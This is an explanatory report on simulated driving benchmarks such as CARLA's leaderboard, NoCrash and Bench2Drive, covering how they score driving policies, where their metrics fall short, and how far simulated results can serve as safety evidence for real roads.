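# Simulated benchmarks for machine-learning driving systems, and what they show about safety on real roads

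## What is a simulated driving benchmark?

A simulated driving benchmark is a standard test, run on a computer, for programs that drive cars. The program being tested, called a *driving policy*, is usually a trained neural network that turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering, throttle and brake commands. It drives a virtual car, the *ego vehicle*, through a fixed set of traffic situations and receives a score at the end. Research groups can compare their results because every policy faces the same situations. In a real car, the policy would be only one part of an *automated driving system*, which is all the hardware and software that drives the vehicle.

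Road tests expose other people to the failures engineers are looking for, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues point out in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). A simulator can stage a dangerous situation cheaply, repeat it, and run many copies at once.

### The parts of a benchmark

A full benchmark has a simulator, a set of scenarios, an interface, a test harness, metrics and a leaderboard. The public competition for CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, has all six.

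The simulator computes where every vehicle and pedestrian in the virtual world is at each moment, and generates the images and readings that the ego vehicle's sensors would produce from its position.

A scenario describes a traffic situation by specifying the road, the weather, the road users and how they behave over time. Examples include merging into a busy lane and giving way to an ambulance. According to CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1*, the competition places its scenarios along routes, each with a starting point and a destination. Teams get 90 routes for training, 20 for validation and 20 for testing. The organisers keep the official evaluation routes secret, which makes it harder to tune a policy to them.

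The interface defines what the policy receives and what it must return. The same manual allows up to eight cameras, two lidars (laser scanners that measure distance) and four radars, plus a satellite positioning receiver, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The interface also provides directions, since no policy can work out from camera images where the trip should end. Each direction is either a command such as "turn left" or a *target point*, a position on the intended route. Fitting an existing policy to a benchmark's interface can require workarounds. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes tests of the driving model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The model has no route input, so the researchers fed each benchmark's navigation command into the input that normally indicates which way to turn.

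The test harness is the benchmark's own software surrounding the policy. It starts each route, supplies the sensor data and directions, and records what happens. In some benchmarks it also operates the virtual steering wheel and pedals on the policy's behalf, so it can affect how the car drives.

Metrics are numbers computed from the record. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the main metric, the driving score, as the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The public leaderboard ranks submissions by this score. CARLA runs all submissions on the same hidden routes and the same type of rented cloud machine, and gives each team 20 attempts a month.

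### One step of the loop

A test run consists of one short cycle, repeated until the route ends or the harness stops the car.

The simulator first renders the sensor data for the current moment. The harness passes the data to the policy along with the directions, and the policy returns its decision. In *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the simulator, the policies produced steering, throttle and brake values at each step. Most end-to-end policies now return a plan instead, a series of positions that the car should pass through over the next few seconds. A controller then has to convert the plan into steering, throttle and brake. Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 routes for CARLA, uses a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that bases its correction on the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The simulator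 applies the controls, computes the ego vehicle's new position, moves the other road users and advances the clock. The harness logs the result, and the simulator renders the next sensor data from the new position.

In Bench2Drive, CARLA runs and logs at 20 steps per simulated second, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026). A car at 50 km/h covers about 70 centimetres per step. Other set-ups are slower, and the main tests in *Lao Siji* ran at 10 steps per second. A simulator may also update the policy's controls less often than it computes motion. *BoschDreams-7V* (2026), a simulator that generates its camera views with a video model, computes the motion of vehicles ten times a second but updates the policy's controls only every 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 11 metres. If a pedestrian steps out just after an update, even a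 perfect policy cannot respond until the next one.

These are simulated seconds, which need not match real time. CARLA's *Foundations* recommends a synchronous mode for testing policies, in which the simulator waits for a signal before it computes the next step. Without it, images from different cameras could show different moments, and a slow program would lose data. But a policy that needs three seconds to reach a decision suffers no disadvantage in this mode, because the simulated traffic stands still until it decides. The score therefore does not measure whether the policy would be fast enough in a real car.

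The cycle stays much the same when the renderer changes. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), the simulator sends the policy's planned path to a separate server, where a video model generates the matching camera images. The simulator then updates its virtual world and gets the next path from the policy.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

This cycle is a *closed-loop* test because the policy's actions move the ego vehicle and so determine what the policy receives next. In an *open-loop* test, the policy receives a recording of a real drive, moment by moment, regardless of what it plans. The test compares its plan with what the human driver did.

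A small fault in a policy illustrates the difference between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Suppose that a car in the middle of its lane has 85 centimetres between its side and the kerb, and that the policy's plan always ends up 10 centimetres too far to the right after one second. In an open-loop test, each plan starts from the car's recorded position, which is always the middle of the lane because the human driver stayed there. The average error is therefore 10 centimetres, and the policy looks excellent. In a closed-loop test, the errors accumulate. The car is 10 centimetres off after one second and 20 after two, and it reaches the kerb in the ninth second.

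The car would drift this way only if the policy did not steer back. A good policy would, and the closed-loop test would then show a harmless wobble. But recordings of competent drivers seldom show how to steer back, because those drivers are rarely out of position. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of lane-centring error to illustrate how small deviations can build up until a car leaves the road. They add that two plans can be equally far from the recorded path even though one is smooth and the other brakes hard for no reason. An open-loop comparison of distances would rate them the same. It can also penalise a good decision, such as pulling out around a parked van a little earlier than the human did.

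Researchers still use open-loop tests because they take few resources to run. The tests need no simulator, and their images and traffic are real. Closed-loop benchmarks remain resource-intensive, and their results vary considerably. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives these as the reasons researchers keep looking for open-loop substitutes.

Some benchmarks combine features of open-loop and closed-loop tests. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts tests by the source of the other road users' movements and of the ego vehicle's sensor data. In an open-loop test, both come from a recording. A typical closed-loop test has simulated sensor data and *reactive agents*, which are simulated road users that respond to the ego vehicle. DriveE2E itself combines simulated sensor data with *log replay*, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle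 does. These movements are realistic because they come from real people, but only as long as the ego vehicle behaves much like the car in the recording. If it brakes where the original car did not, the car behind will not brake in response. Reactive agents would, but their behaviour is only as realistic as the program that controls them. In a closed-loop test, the policy's mistakes therefore always affect the situations it faces next, but other road users may not react to them.

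### How driving systems work and learn

Engineers build driving software in two main ways. In a *modular* system, perception finds the objects and lanes, localization estimates where the car is, planning chooses a path, and control turns the path into steering and braking. In an *end-to-end* system, one trained network maps sensor input to a driving plan. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 system that steered from camera and laser input using a network with a single hidden layer of 29 units. When a modular system fails, engineers can look for the module at fault, but an early mistake affects the later modules, so a misread traffic light leads to a wrong plan and possibly a collision. End-to-end systems have fewer parts to connect, but it is much harder to find out why one made a bad decision. The choice also affects what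 a benchmark must simulate. A test of a planning module alone can supply a list of nearby objects and their positions, while an end-to-end system needs simulated sensor data at every step, which accounts for much of the computation and much of the doubt about realism.

Training methods also differ. In *imitation learning*, developers collect an expert driver's sensor data and the actions that followed, then adjust the network to minimise the average difference between its output and the expert's actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy drives without an expert to copy, a formula scores the result as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

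In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one policy by imitation, using about 14 hours of human driving, and another by reinforcement learning. The second policy had no human examples and trained for 10 million simulation steps, roughly 12 days of non-stop driving. Its reward rose with speed and progress towards the destination, and fell with collision damage and overlap onto the pavement or the opposite lane. Developers now often use the two methods in sequence. Yang and colleagues describe a first stage of imitation and a second stage of refinement, for which reinforcement learning is one of several options. The kerb example suggests why a second stage is useful. Imitation on recordings is open-loop, so a policy can complete it without ever having been exposed to the consequences of its own errors.

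### Who is driving

Cars on the road with automated functions differ in what they leave to the human. SAE's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines six levels, from 0 to 5, by the roles the design gives the person and the system, not by how well either performs. According to *Levels of Automation*, a one-page guide from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the person drives and monitors the road up to Level 2, however much the car assists. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives within a limited service area, and nobody needs to be ready to take over. At Level 5 the same is true without the limit on area.

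Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and Waymo's ride service are on opposite sides of that line. Tesla's system can change lanes and make turns, but in August 2026 it was still a Level 2 system, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), and the driver was responsible at all times. Waymo's service carries passengers with no human driver, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported its expansion to 14 cities.

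Simulated driving benchmarks usually do not include a supervising human, so the score measures the driving policy alone. This is closer to Waymo's situation than to that of a Tesla with a supervising driver. An attentive Tesla driver might have prevented a collision that occurs in the simulation, and a clean run does not show whether that driver would have stayed attentive.

### Three uses of simulation

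Developers use simulators to train driving policies, to compare them, and to produce evidence that a particular system is safe. These uses make different demands on the simulator, but they are easy to confuse because the same software can serve all three. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which generates virtual cities with a learned model, uses the same interface for evaluation and reinforcement learning. Some developers even use a benchmark's score directly as the training reward, as Yang and colleagues report.

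In training, developers use the simulator to change the policy, and the simulator's flaws matter only if they leave the policy driving badly. Developers can check that afterwards in other ways. The evidence so far from X-World's developer is that its own road testers noticed qualitative improvements.

When a simulator is used to compare driving policies, each policy stays fixed and the simulator has to rank them correctly. Some simulation errors don't affect the ranking. For example, if virtual rain interferes with cameras less than real rain does, the ranking can still be right as long as the error helps all policies equally.

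Safety evidence must show how often one automated driving system, with its own sensors, vehicle and software version, will cause harm in its *operational design domain*, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to drive. Showing that it is better than a rival is not enough. Simulated rain that is too easy for every system makes the estimate of harm wrong, even if it leaves their ranking unchanged. Lambertenghi and colleagues call the result false confidence, where the simulator fails to expose failures that occur in reality. This is one way the reality gap, the difference between simulated and real outcomes, can mislead. They also note that a change of software can call for fresh evidence.

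A benchmark with few routes is also unlikely to reveal rare faults. If one policy completes all 220 routes of Bench2Drive without a collision and another crashes on 20 of them, the first did better on the test. But a fault that causes a collision once in 10,000 such routes would have only about a 2% chance of appearing in its run.

*BoschDreams-7V* describes an AI agent that turns problem reports from a company's vehicles into virtual scenes, which are used both to retrain the planner and as pass/fail tests. If the retrained planner passes such a scene, that is a good sign that the developers have fixed the reported fault, but only weak evidence about faults that nobody has reported yet.

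Researchers built the public driving benchmarks to compare driving systems. The rest of this report addresses the harder question of how far the results can also count as evidence of safety.

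## Why did the move from games to cars call for standard simulated tests?

Neural networks steered real vehicles decades before researchers had a standard way to compare them. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used the ALVINN network to steer the Navlab, a Chevrolet van fitted with computers. Pomerleau explained in *ALVINN* that real training images were hard to collect in enough variety, and that changing the camera's angle would have meant collecting them all again. He therefore trained the network on 1,200 artificial road images, which were difficult to tell from real ones at the low resolution it used. The network then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

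The artificial images differed from real ones in ways that affected driving. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), reported that a network trained on gently curving artificial roads performed poorly at a sharp real bend. In the new training method, the network learned from about five minutes of human driving. Recordings of good driving don't show how to recover from mistakes, so Pomerleau's software shifted each camera image sideways to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be off centre, and adjusted the steering to match. Networks trained this way drove the Navlab at up to 20 mph, its top speed, for stretches of up to half a mile.

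NVIDIA, the chip maker, returned to the idea with far more data and computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network on about 72 hours of human driving to steer from a single front camera. They too needed off-centre views, and got some from two extra cameras on the left and right of the windscreen.

Before each road test, the NVIDIA team tried the network in a simulator made from recorded video of about 100 miles of roads in one New Jersey county. The simulator shifted and rotated each frame to approximate what the camera would have shown if the network had been steering. When the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the centre of the lane, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. This was already a closed-loop test of steering, but NVIDIA chose the routes and the scoring rule itself.

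### Shared tests in games

Researchers who trained programs to play games could compare their results more easily than those who worked on driving. The Arcade Learning Environment, which dates from 2012, let programs play dozens of Atari 2600 games through one software interface. In 2015 a team at DeepMind reported results for a single learning algorithm on 49 of them. Anyone with a computer could run the same games, score them the same way and see whether a new algorithm did better.

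The nearest equivalent for driving was TORCS, an open-source racing game that researchers used to test reinforcement learning and other approaches to automated driving. But according to Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced CARLA in 2017, such racing simulators had no pedestrians, intersections, cross traffic or traffic rules.

Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial game set in a detailed fictional city, had the streets that TORCS lacked. Researchers used its images to train and test perception systems, which need images with every object labelled. Labelling the game's images takes much less time than labelling photographs by hand, because the graphics software already has information about what it is drawing. The game was less useful for testing a driving policy, because researchers could not specify the situations or sensors in enough detail and got no detailed feedback when a car broke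 a traffic rule.

### What changes on a road

A high score is the goal of an Atari game, but a driving score only approximates what people want from a car, which includes arriving, not hurting anyone and not alarming the driver behind. This difference appears even in a racing game when someone asks about safety. The University of Maryland's *Improving self-driving vehicles via Mario Kart simulations* describes engineers who trained a program to play Mario Kart by giving it points for finishing a lap and not hitting the wall. To check whether it drove safely, they extracted its path and speed and compared them with separate standards.

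Game researchers also test a program in the same world where it will be used, such as an Atari game. Virtual streets only resemble the real ones where a car will drive, and this kind of difference caused ALVINN's trouble with sharp bends.

Cars can also fail in a simulator without hurting anyone. When a car hit a pedestrian in the first version of CARLA, the simulator deleted the pedestrian and soon placed a new one somewhere else. Reinforcement learning relies on harmless failures like this, because a policy that starts with no examples has to make mistakes in order to learn. Dosovitskiy and colleagues noted that such training commonly runs for hundreds of millions of steps, equivalent to months of experience. Letting a real car make mistakes in a city for that long would be too dangerous.

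Finally, game researchers usually care about average performance, and a bad round has no consequences beyond that round. On the road, an average can hide the most important event. Suppose a policy drives 99,999 ten-mile trips smoothly and kills a pedestrian on the next one. Its average scores for comfort and progress would be excellent, but its death rate would be one per million miles, roughly 90 times the rate for US traffic as a whole.

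A simulated benchmark restores much of what driving researchers had in games: an agreed score, the ability to restart at will, and the same world for everyone. These features make it possible to compare systems, but they are also the main ways a simulated drive differs from a real one.

### Results that nobody could compare

Without a shared test, even two results from the same campus could be hard to compare. ALVINN drove a wooded path at half a metre per second, and another Carnegie Mellon group drove the same course at one metre per second using conventional image processing. But the other group's program ran on a much faster computer, so the difference in speed did not show which method was better. Pomerleau wrote that more tests in varied weather and light would be "crucial for making legitimate performance comparisons".

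Comparisons between institutions were even harder because the vehicle, the route and the training data all differed. Pomerleau's van, the Navlab, reached its top speed of 20 mph on several kinds of road. A German system that Ernst Dickmanns designed and built specifically for highways reached 60 mph on the autobahn. These speeds are not enough to determine how either program would have performed in the other's vehicle.

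The choice of metric also made results hard to compare. In simulation, Bojarski and colleagues measured "autonomy", the percentage of time the network could drive the car. They assumed each intervention would take a human six seconds, so ten interventions in ten minutes gave a score of 90%. If they had assumed 12 seconds, the same drive would have scored 80%. On the road, they reported about 98% for a typical trip from their office in Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road onto another. A group that counted those manoeuvres could have scored lower even with a better network.

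NVIDIA reported that a later version of the network, called PilotNet, steered for an average of about 500 km on highways before a disengagement, when the system has to hand back control. The company warned that this figure was "not directly comparable to most other published measurements", because PilotNet used no lidar, radar or maps. The number of disengagements also depends on the safety driver, since a nervous driver takes over earlier than a relaxed one.

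Competitions could solve part of the problem by putting rival vehicles on the same course, as DARPA, the US military's research agency, did in 2004, 2005 and 2007. But each team needed a full-size robotic vehicle, and a group with a new idea a year later could not test it in the same race with the same traffic.

### How many miles would a road test need?

Even if a developer could afford the cars and everyone agreed on the route, a road test would have to be extremely long to provide any evidence about deaths, because fatal crashes are rare per mile.

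The calculation is short. Let F be the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − F, so the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To find the largest F that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

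n × ln(1 − F) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F. Therefore nF ≈ 3, and:

F ≈ 3/n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. If the true rate were any higher, the car would drive that far without failing less than one time in 20. After 300 miles without a failure, for example, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the car fails no more than about once in 100 miles.

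*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to US traffic deaths. In 2013 there were 32,719 deaths, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph, day and night, covers 21.9 million miles a year, so the test would take about 12.5 years.

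The latest official figures hardly change the answer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 294 million miles, or 13.4 years for the same fleet. But the rate is usually lower in the first half of the year, so a full year is a fairer comparison with 2013. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. It takes longer to show that a machine is at least as safe as human drivers when those drivers are safer. In 2021, when the rate reached 1.38, about 217 million miles would have been enough.

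These figures are also minimums, because they assume no deaths. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and a fleet twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed for two harder results: measuring a fleet's failure rate to within 20%, and showing that the rate is 20% lower than human drivers' rate. For the second, they required an 80% chance that the test would detect a real improvement of that size. The table gives the distance needed for each result at 95% confidence, with the time for the same 100-car fleet in brackets.

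| Type of failure (human rate per 100 million miles) | Rate no higher than the human rate, after a perfect record | Rate to within 20% | Rate 20% lower than the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (1.09) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 11 billion miles (500 years) |
| Reported injuries (77) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |
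| Reported crashes (190) | 1.6 million miles (1 month) | 51 million miles (2.3 years) | 65 million miles (3 years) |

The rows for injuries and crashes show that a developer can learn a good deal about ordinary crashes from a few years of driving. But a low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, because a system could avoid minor crashes and still fail in the rare situations that kill people. The crash figures for human drivers are also uncertain, because drivers do not report every crash.

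Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety", and listed simulation among the methods that should supplement road tests. They added that even all these methods together might not establish safety before cars went on sale. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) complained that they had not cited two similar analyses from aerospace, published more than 20 years earlier by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini.

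They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of in 2016. That assumption is now out of date, since Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. The formula still holds, and it also applies to simulated miles. A computer can run 275 million of them, and some methods need far fewer because they concentrate on dangerous situations. But the result only bounds the failure rate in simulation, which may differ from the rate on the road.

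### Why a software update weakens the evidence

The derivation also assumed that F stayed constant, but a software update can change it. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million clean miles, and an update then introduces a fault that kills someone once in 10 million miles, about nine times the human rate. The earlier miles could not have revealed this fault because it did not exist yet. The 100-car fleet would need to drive 30 million clean miles with the new version to rule out a death rate that high, which would take about 16 months.

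Developers rarely go 16 months without updating their software. If this fleet received an update every six weeks, each version would drive about 2.5 million miles. With no deaths over that distance, the upper bound on the death rate would be roughly 119 per 100 million miles, more than 100 times the human rate. Even if every update improved the system, the developer could not prove it from the deaths recorded for any one version.

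Miles driven before a software change still count as some evidence afterwards. If engineers change only the module that reads speed-limit signs, they can argue that emergency braking works as it did before, and can test the connections between the two. That argument is harder to make for an end-to-end network. Bojarski and colleagues pointed out that they could not cleanly separate the parts of their network that recognised the road from the parts that steered. Retraining can alter any of the network's internal settings, so an improvement at roundabouts might come with worse behaviour at crossings. Developers cannot use the 3/n formula to work out how much the earlier miles should count.

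Simulation is useful here even if it is not perfectly realistic. Engineers can run the old and new versions through the same scenarios overnight and look for any that only the new version fails. They would then find some new faults before the car returned to the road, though only those the scenarios exposed.

### Building a shared test

In 2017, Dosovitskiy and colleagues argued for the CARLA simulator on the grounds that most research groups could not train or test an urban driving policy in the physical world. Equipping and operating even one robotic car took substantial funds and staff, and one car could not collect enough examples of the unusual situations that a policy has to handle. Simulation would let more groups take part. The researchers also argued that safety testing required simulation because some situations, such as a child running into the road in front of the car, are too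 dangerous to stage.

Existing simulators, including TORCS and Grand Theft Auto V, were poor tests of city driving. CARLA therefore provided a city with traffic and pedestrians, let researchers configure the sensors and weather, and recorded collisions and other infractions. Its code and its digital buildings and vehicles were released for free so that other groups could run the same tests.

A simulator could make results comparable, but it could not show whether they would hold on a physical vehicle. The AI Driving Olympics, first held in December 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to do both. *The AI Driving Olympics* (2019) described the ability of deep learning and reinforcement learning to outperform traditional methods on physical robots as still "largely unproven". The competition used Duckietown, a model town with small wheeled robots, and its tasks ranged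 from following a lane to managing a fleet. Entrants did not need their own robot because they could send in their code for the organisers to run, according to Robohub's *The AI driving olympics (the duckies go to NIPS!)* (2018).

The organisers evaluated entries first in simulation, then on standard hardware and finally at the live event. This removed the differences in vehicles and routes that had made earlier results hard to compare, while keeping a physical test. Zilly, Tani and colleagues (2019), in *The AI Driving Olympics at NeurIPS 2018*, concluded from the first competition that robotics still lacked good benchmarks and needed better ways to bridge the gap between simulation and reality. Duckietown's vehicles are also scaled down, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that physical tests on such vehicles do not by themselves establish that the results transfer to full-size ones.

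## How does a benchmark built on a game engine score a driving policy?

A game engine tracks every object in its world because it has to draw them. CARLA runs on a game engine, Unreal Engine 4, so its test harness can detect infractions without a human watching. The version that Dosovitskiy and colleagues released in 2017 already recorded the impact of collisions, the share of the car's footprint on the pavement or in the opposite lane, and the state of every traffic light. Turning this data into a score is harder. Researchers have changed the scoring rules several times since then, usually to fix a fault in an earlier test.

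### Two towns and four tasks

The first CARLA benchmark used two small towns, one with 2.9 km of road for training and one with 1.4 km for testing. In the easiest task, the policy drove straight to a destination on an empty street. The second task added a turn, the third was a longer trip through the empty town, and the hardest added cars and pedestrians to that kind of trip. A policy drove 25 episodes for each combination of task, town and set of weather conditions. It passed an episode if it arrived within the time needed to drive the best route at 10 km/h, and it was allowed to ignore speed limits and red lights.

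Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested their imitation and reinforcement-learning policies and a modular policy that used trained networks for perception and hand-written rules for planning. The table gives the percentage of episodes each policy completed on the hardest task.

| Policy | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
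| Imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

New weather made little difference to the two better policies, but a new town cut their success by more than half. The researchers thought this was because the policies had trained in four kinds of weather but only one town. The modular policy tended to either work well or fail completely, because its rules could not plan a path when its perception network failed to find the road.

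The reinforcement-learning policy did badly even though it had trained on far more driving than the imitation policy. In the training town, it hit another car every 580 metres. It avoided pedestrians fairly well, driving 17.8 km between collisions with them, compared with 6.35 km for the imitation policy, perhaps because its reward included a large penalty for hitting pedestrians.

### NoCrash: a collision ends the episode

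In the 2017 benchmark, a policy could hit a car, carry on to its destination and still pass. The harness recorded the collision separately. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) pointed out this fault in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They also noted that three of the four tasks had no traffic, so the benchmark mostly tested lane keeping and right-angle turns. The separate count of infractions was also imprecise, because it was unclear whether leaving the road and then hitting a wall counted as one infraction or two.

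The replacement benchmark, NoCrash, counts an episode as failed as soon as the car collides with more than a set force. The policy drives between the same start and end points in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic, so any drop in its success rate as traffic increases shows how much trouble the traffic causes.

The researchers' own imitation policy, CILRS, scored much lower under the new rules when there was traffic. In the new town and weather, it completed 90% of episodes on the hardest task of the 2017 benchmark. On NoCrash, in the same town and weather, it completed 90% with the town empty, 56% in regular traffic and 24% in dense traffic. The comparison slightly exaggerates the drop, because the 2017 figure comes from the best of five training runs and the NoCrash figures are averages.

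On NoCrash, some cars also stopped and never set off again. The fault came from the training recordings, in which a stationary car usually stays still for the next moment, so a policy can learn not to accelerate when it is stationary. More training data made the fault more common.

Chance in training also affected scores. Codevilla and colleagues trained two copies of CILRS that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting values and the order of the training data. One copy crashed into vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. Across 12 training runs, the success rate on tasks with traffic could change by up to 42%. A ranking based on one training run per method could therefore place a method higher because of its seed.

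NoCrash still did not fail a policy for running a red light. It also became too easy for the best policies. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reported near-perfect driving at every traffic level.

### Scenarios from crash records

Since version 1.0, CARLA's public leaderboard has counted traffic violations in the main score and placed hazards along the route instead of relying on random traffic to produce them. According to CARLA Leaderboard's *Traffic Scenarios*, the organisers chose the hazards from the pre-crash typology of the US regulator NHTSA. The hazards include a left turn across oncoming traffic, a car ahead that brakes suddenly, and a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle.

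The typology classifies what vehicles were doing just before they crashed. *Pre-crash scenario typology for crash avoidance research* (2007) sorted about 5.9 million crashes from US data for 2004 into 37 scenarios, and estimated how often each occurred and what it cost. It covered only police-reported crashes involving at least one car or other light vehicle.

Crash records are a sensible source of hard situations, but these records cover human drivers, and a trained policy can fail in ways that few humans would. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger et al., 2024) describes a policy that waited for a gap in oncoming traffic and pulled out correctly around a construction site. Once the traffic cones had left its camera image, it stayed in the oncoming lane, often until it hit someone.

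### The driving score

Leaderboard 1.0 combined progress and infractions in a single number, the driving score. For each route:

driving score = R × P

R is the percentage of the route that the car completed. P is the infraction penalty, which starts at 1. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, the harness multiplies P by a fixed factor each time the car commits an infraction. The final score is the average of R × P over all routes.

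Suppose a car completes its route but hits another vehicle (0.60) and runs a red light (0.70). Its score is:

100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42

If it had committed the same infractions but stopped halfway, it would have scored 21.

The table lists the factors from CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* and the coefficients for version 2.1, which uses a different formula. *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* has the same factors as version 2.0 for the first five infractions and none for the last three.

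| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Taking over four minutes to get past a blockage | 0.70 | 0.40 |
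| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | as low as 0.70 | up to 0.40 |

The factors reflect the organisers' judgement of severity, and some of the results are odd. Under version 2.0, a car that runs two red lights without hitting anyone scores lower (49) than one that hits a pedestrian (50).

The harness ends a route early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it or does nothing for 180 simulated seconds. The car keeps the score it has earned up to that point.

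### Long routes and very low scores

Jia, Yang and colleagues argued in *Bench2Drive* (2024) that the older CARLA routes tested only basic skills, such as following a lane, turning, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. Leaderboard 2.0 made the test much harder. Zimmerlin and colleagues counted 38 new scenarios, some requiring high speeds or a detour into the oncoming lane. The public validation routes average 12.39 km and contain around 100 scenarios each. Navigation is also harder because the target points can be 200 metres apart, compared with an average of about 30 metres in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), which used the older kind of route.

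Zimmerlin and colleagues listed early scores from 1.2 to 6.9 out of 100 on the secret test routes. Their own policy, TransFuser++, scored 5.6 and completed an average of about 12% of each route.

The formula explains part of this. A car that completes the route and handles 95 of 100 scenarios perfectly, but hits another vehicle in each of the other five, scores 100 × 0.60⁵, or 7.8. Scores this low make it hard to tell a fairly good policy from a bad one.

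Under this formula, a car could also score higher by stopping early. Suppose the five collisions happen 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the way along the route. A car that stops just before the second collision has completed 30% of the route with one collision and scores 18, more than twice what it would get for finishing. Zimmerlin and colleagues showed mathematically that the metric encouraged early stopping, and CARLA's organisers acknowledged that teams had discovered this and were looking for the best moment to stop.

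In March 2025 the organisers introduced version 2.1, which kept the routes and scenarios but changed the penalty to:

P = 1 / (1 + the sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The car with five collisions now scores 22 if it finishes the route and 18 if it stops just before the second collision. The score for the earlier example, in which the car hits one vehicle and runs one red light, rises from 42 to 47.6 with no change in the driving. The organisers therefore advise against comparing scores from the two versions.

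### Bench2Drive: one hazard per route

Jia and colleagues dealt with the low scores differently, by cutting the routes into short pieces. Each route in their benchmark, Bench2Drive, is about 150 metres long and contains one scenario. The benchmark has 44 scenarios, of which 39 come from Leaderboard 2.0 and five are new. Each scenario has five routes in different places and weather, for a total of 220 routes.

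Bench2Drive's use of short routes is meant to avoid two problems with long ones. One or two extra infractions on a long route can change the score a great deal. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a car that completes 90% of a route scores 90 if it runs no red lights, 63 if it runs one and 44.1 if it runs two. An average over long routes also cannot show which skills a policy lacks, so Bench2Drive reports separate results for merging, overtaking, emergency braking, giving way and obeying traffic signs. Some of these results are based on few tests. Giving way has only two scenarios, with ten routes in total, so a single route changes the result by ten percentage points.

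Another problem was that research groups collected their own training data, so if one policy beat another, the cause could be a better method or better data. Jia and colleagues released an official training set of two million frames, recorded by a policy called Think2Drive, but the problem remained because groups could still use other data. When TransFuser++ scored 84.21 on Bench2Drive, about 20 points more than the best earlier policy, Zimmerlin and colleagues attributed part of its lead to the program that had generated their training data.

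Unlike the 2017 benchmark, Bench2Drive does not test whether a policy can drive somewhere new, because its routes are in the same towns as its training data.

### Success rate and slow driving

Bench2Drive reports a driving score and a success rate, which is the share of routes the car completes in time without any infraction. The route that scored 42 in the example above would count as a failure, and so would a completed route that scored 80 because the car ran one stop sign.

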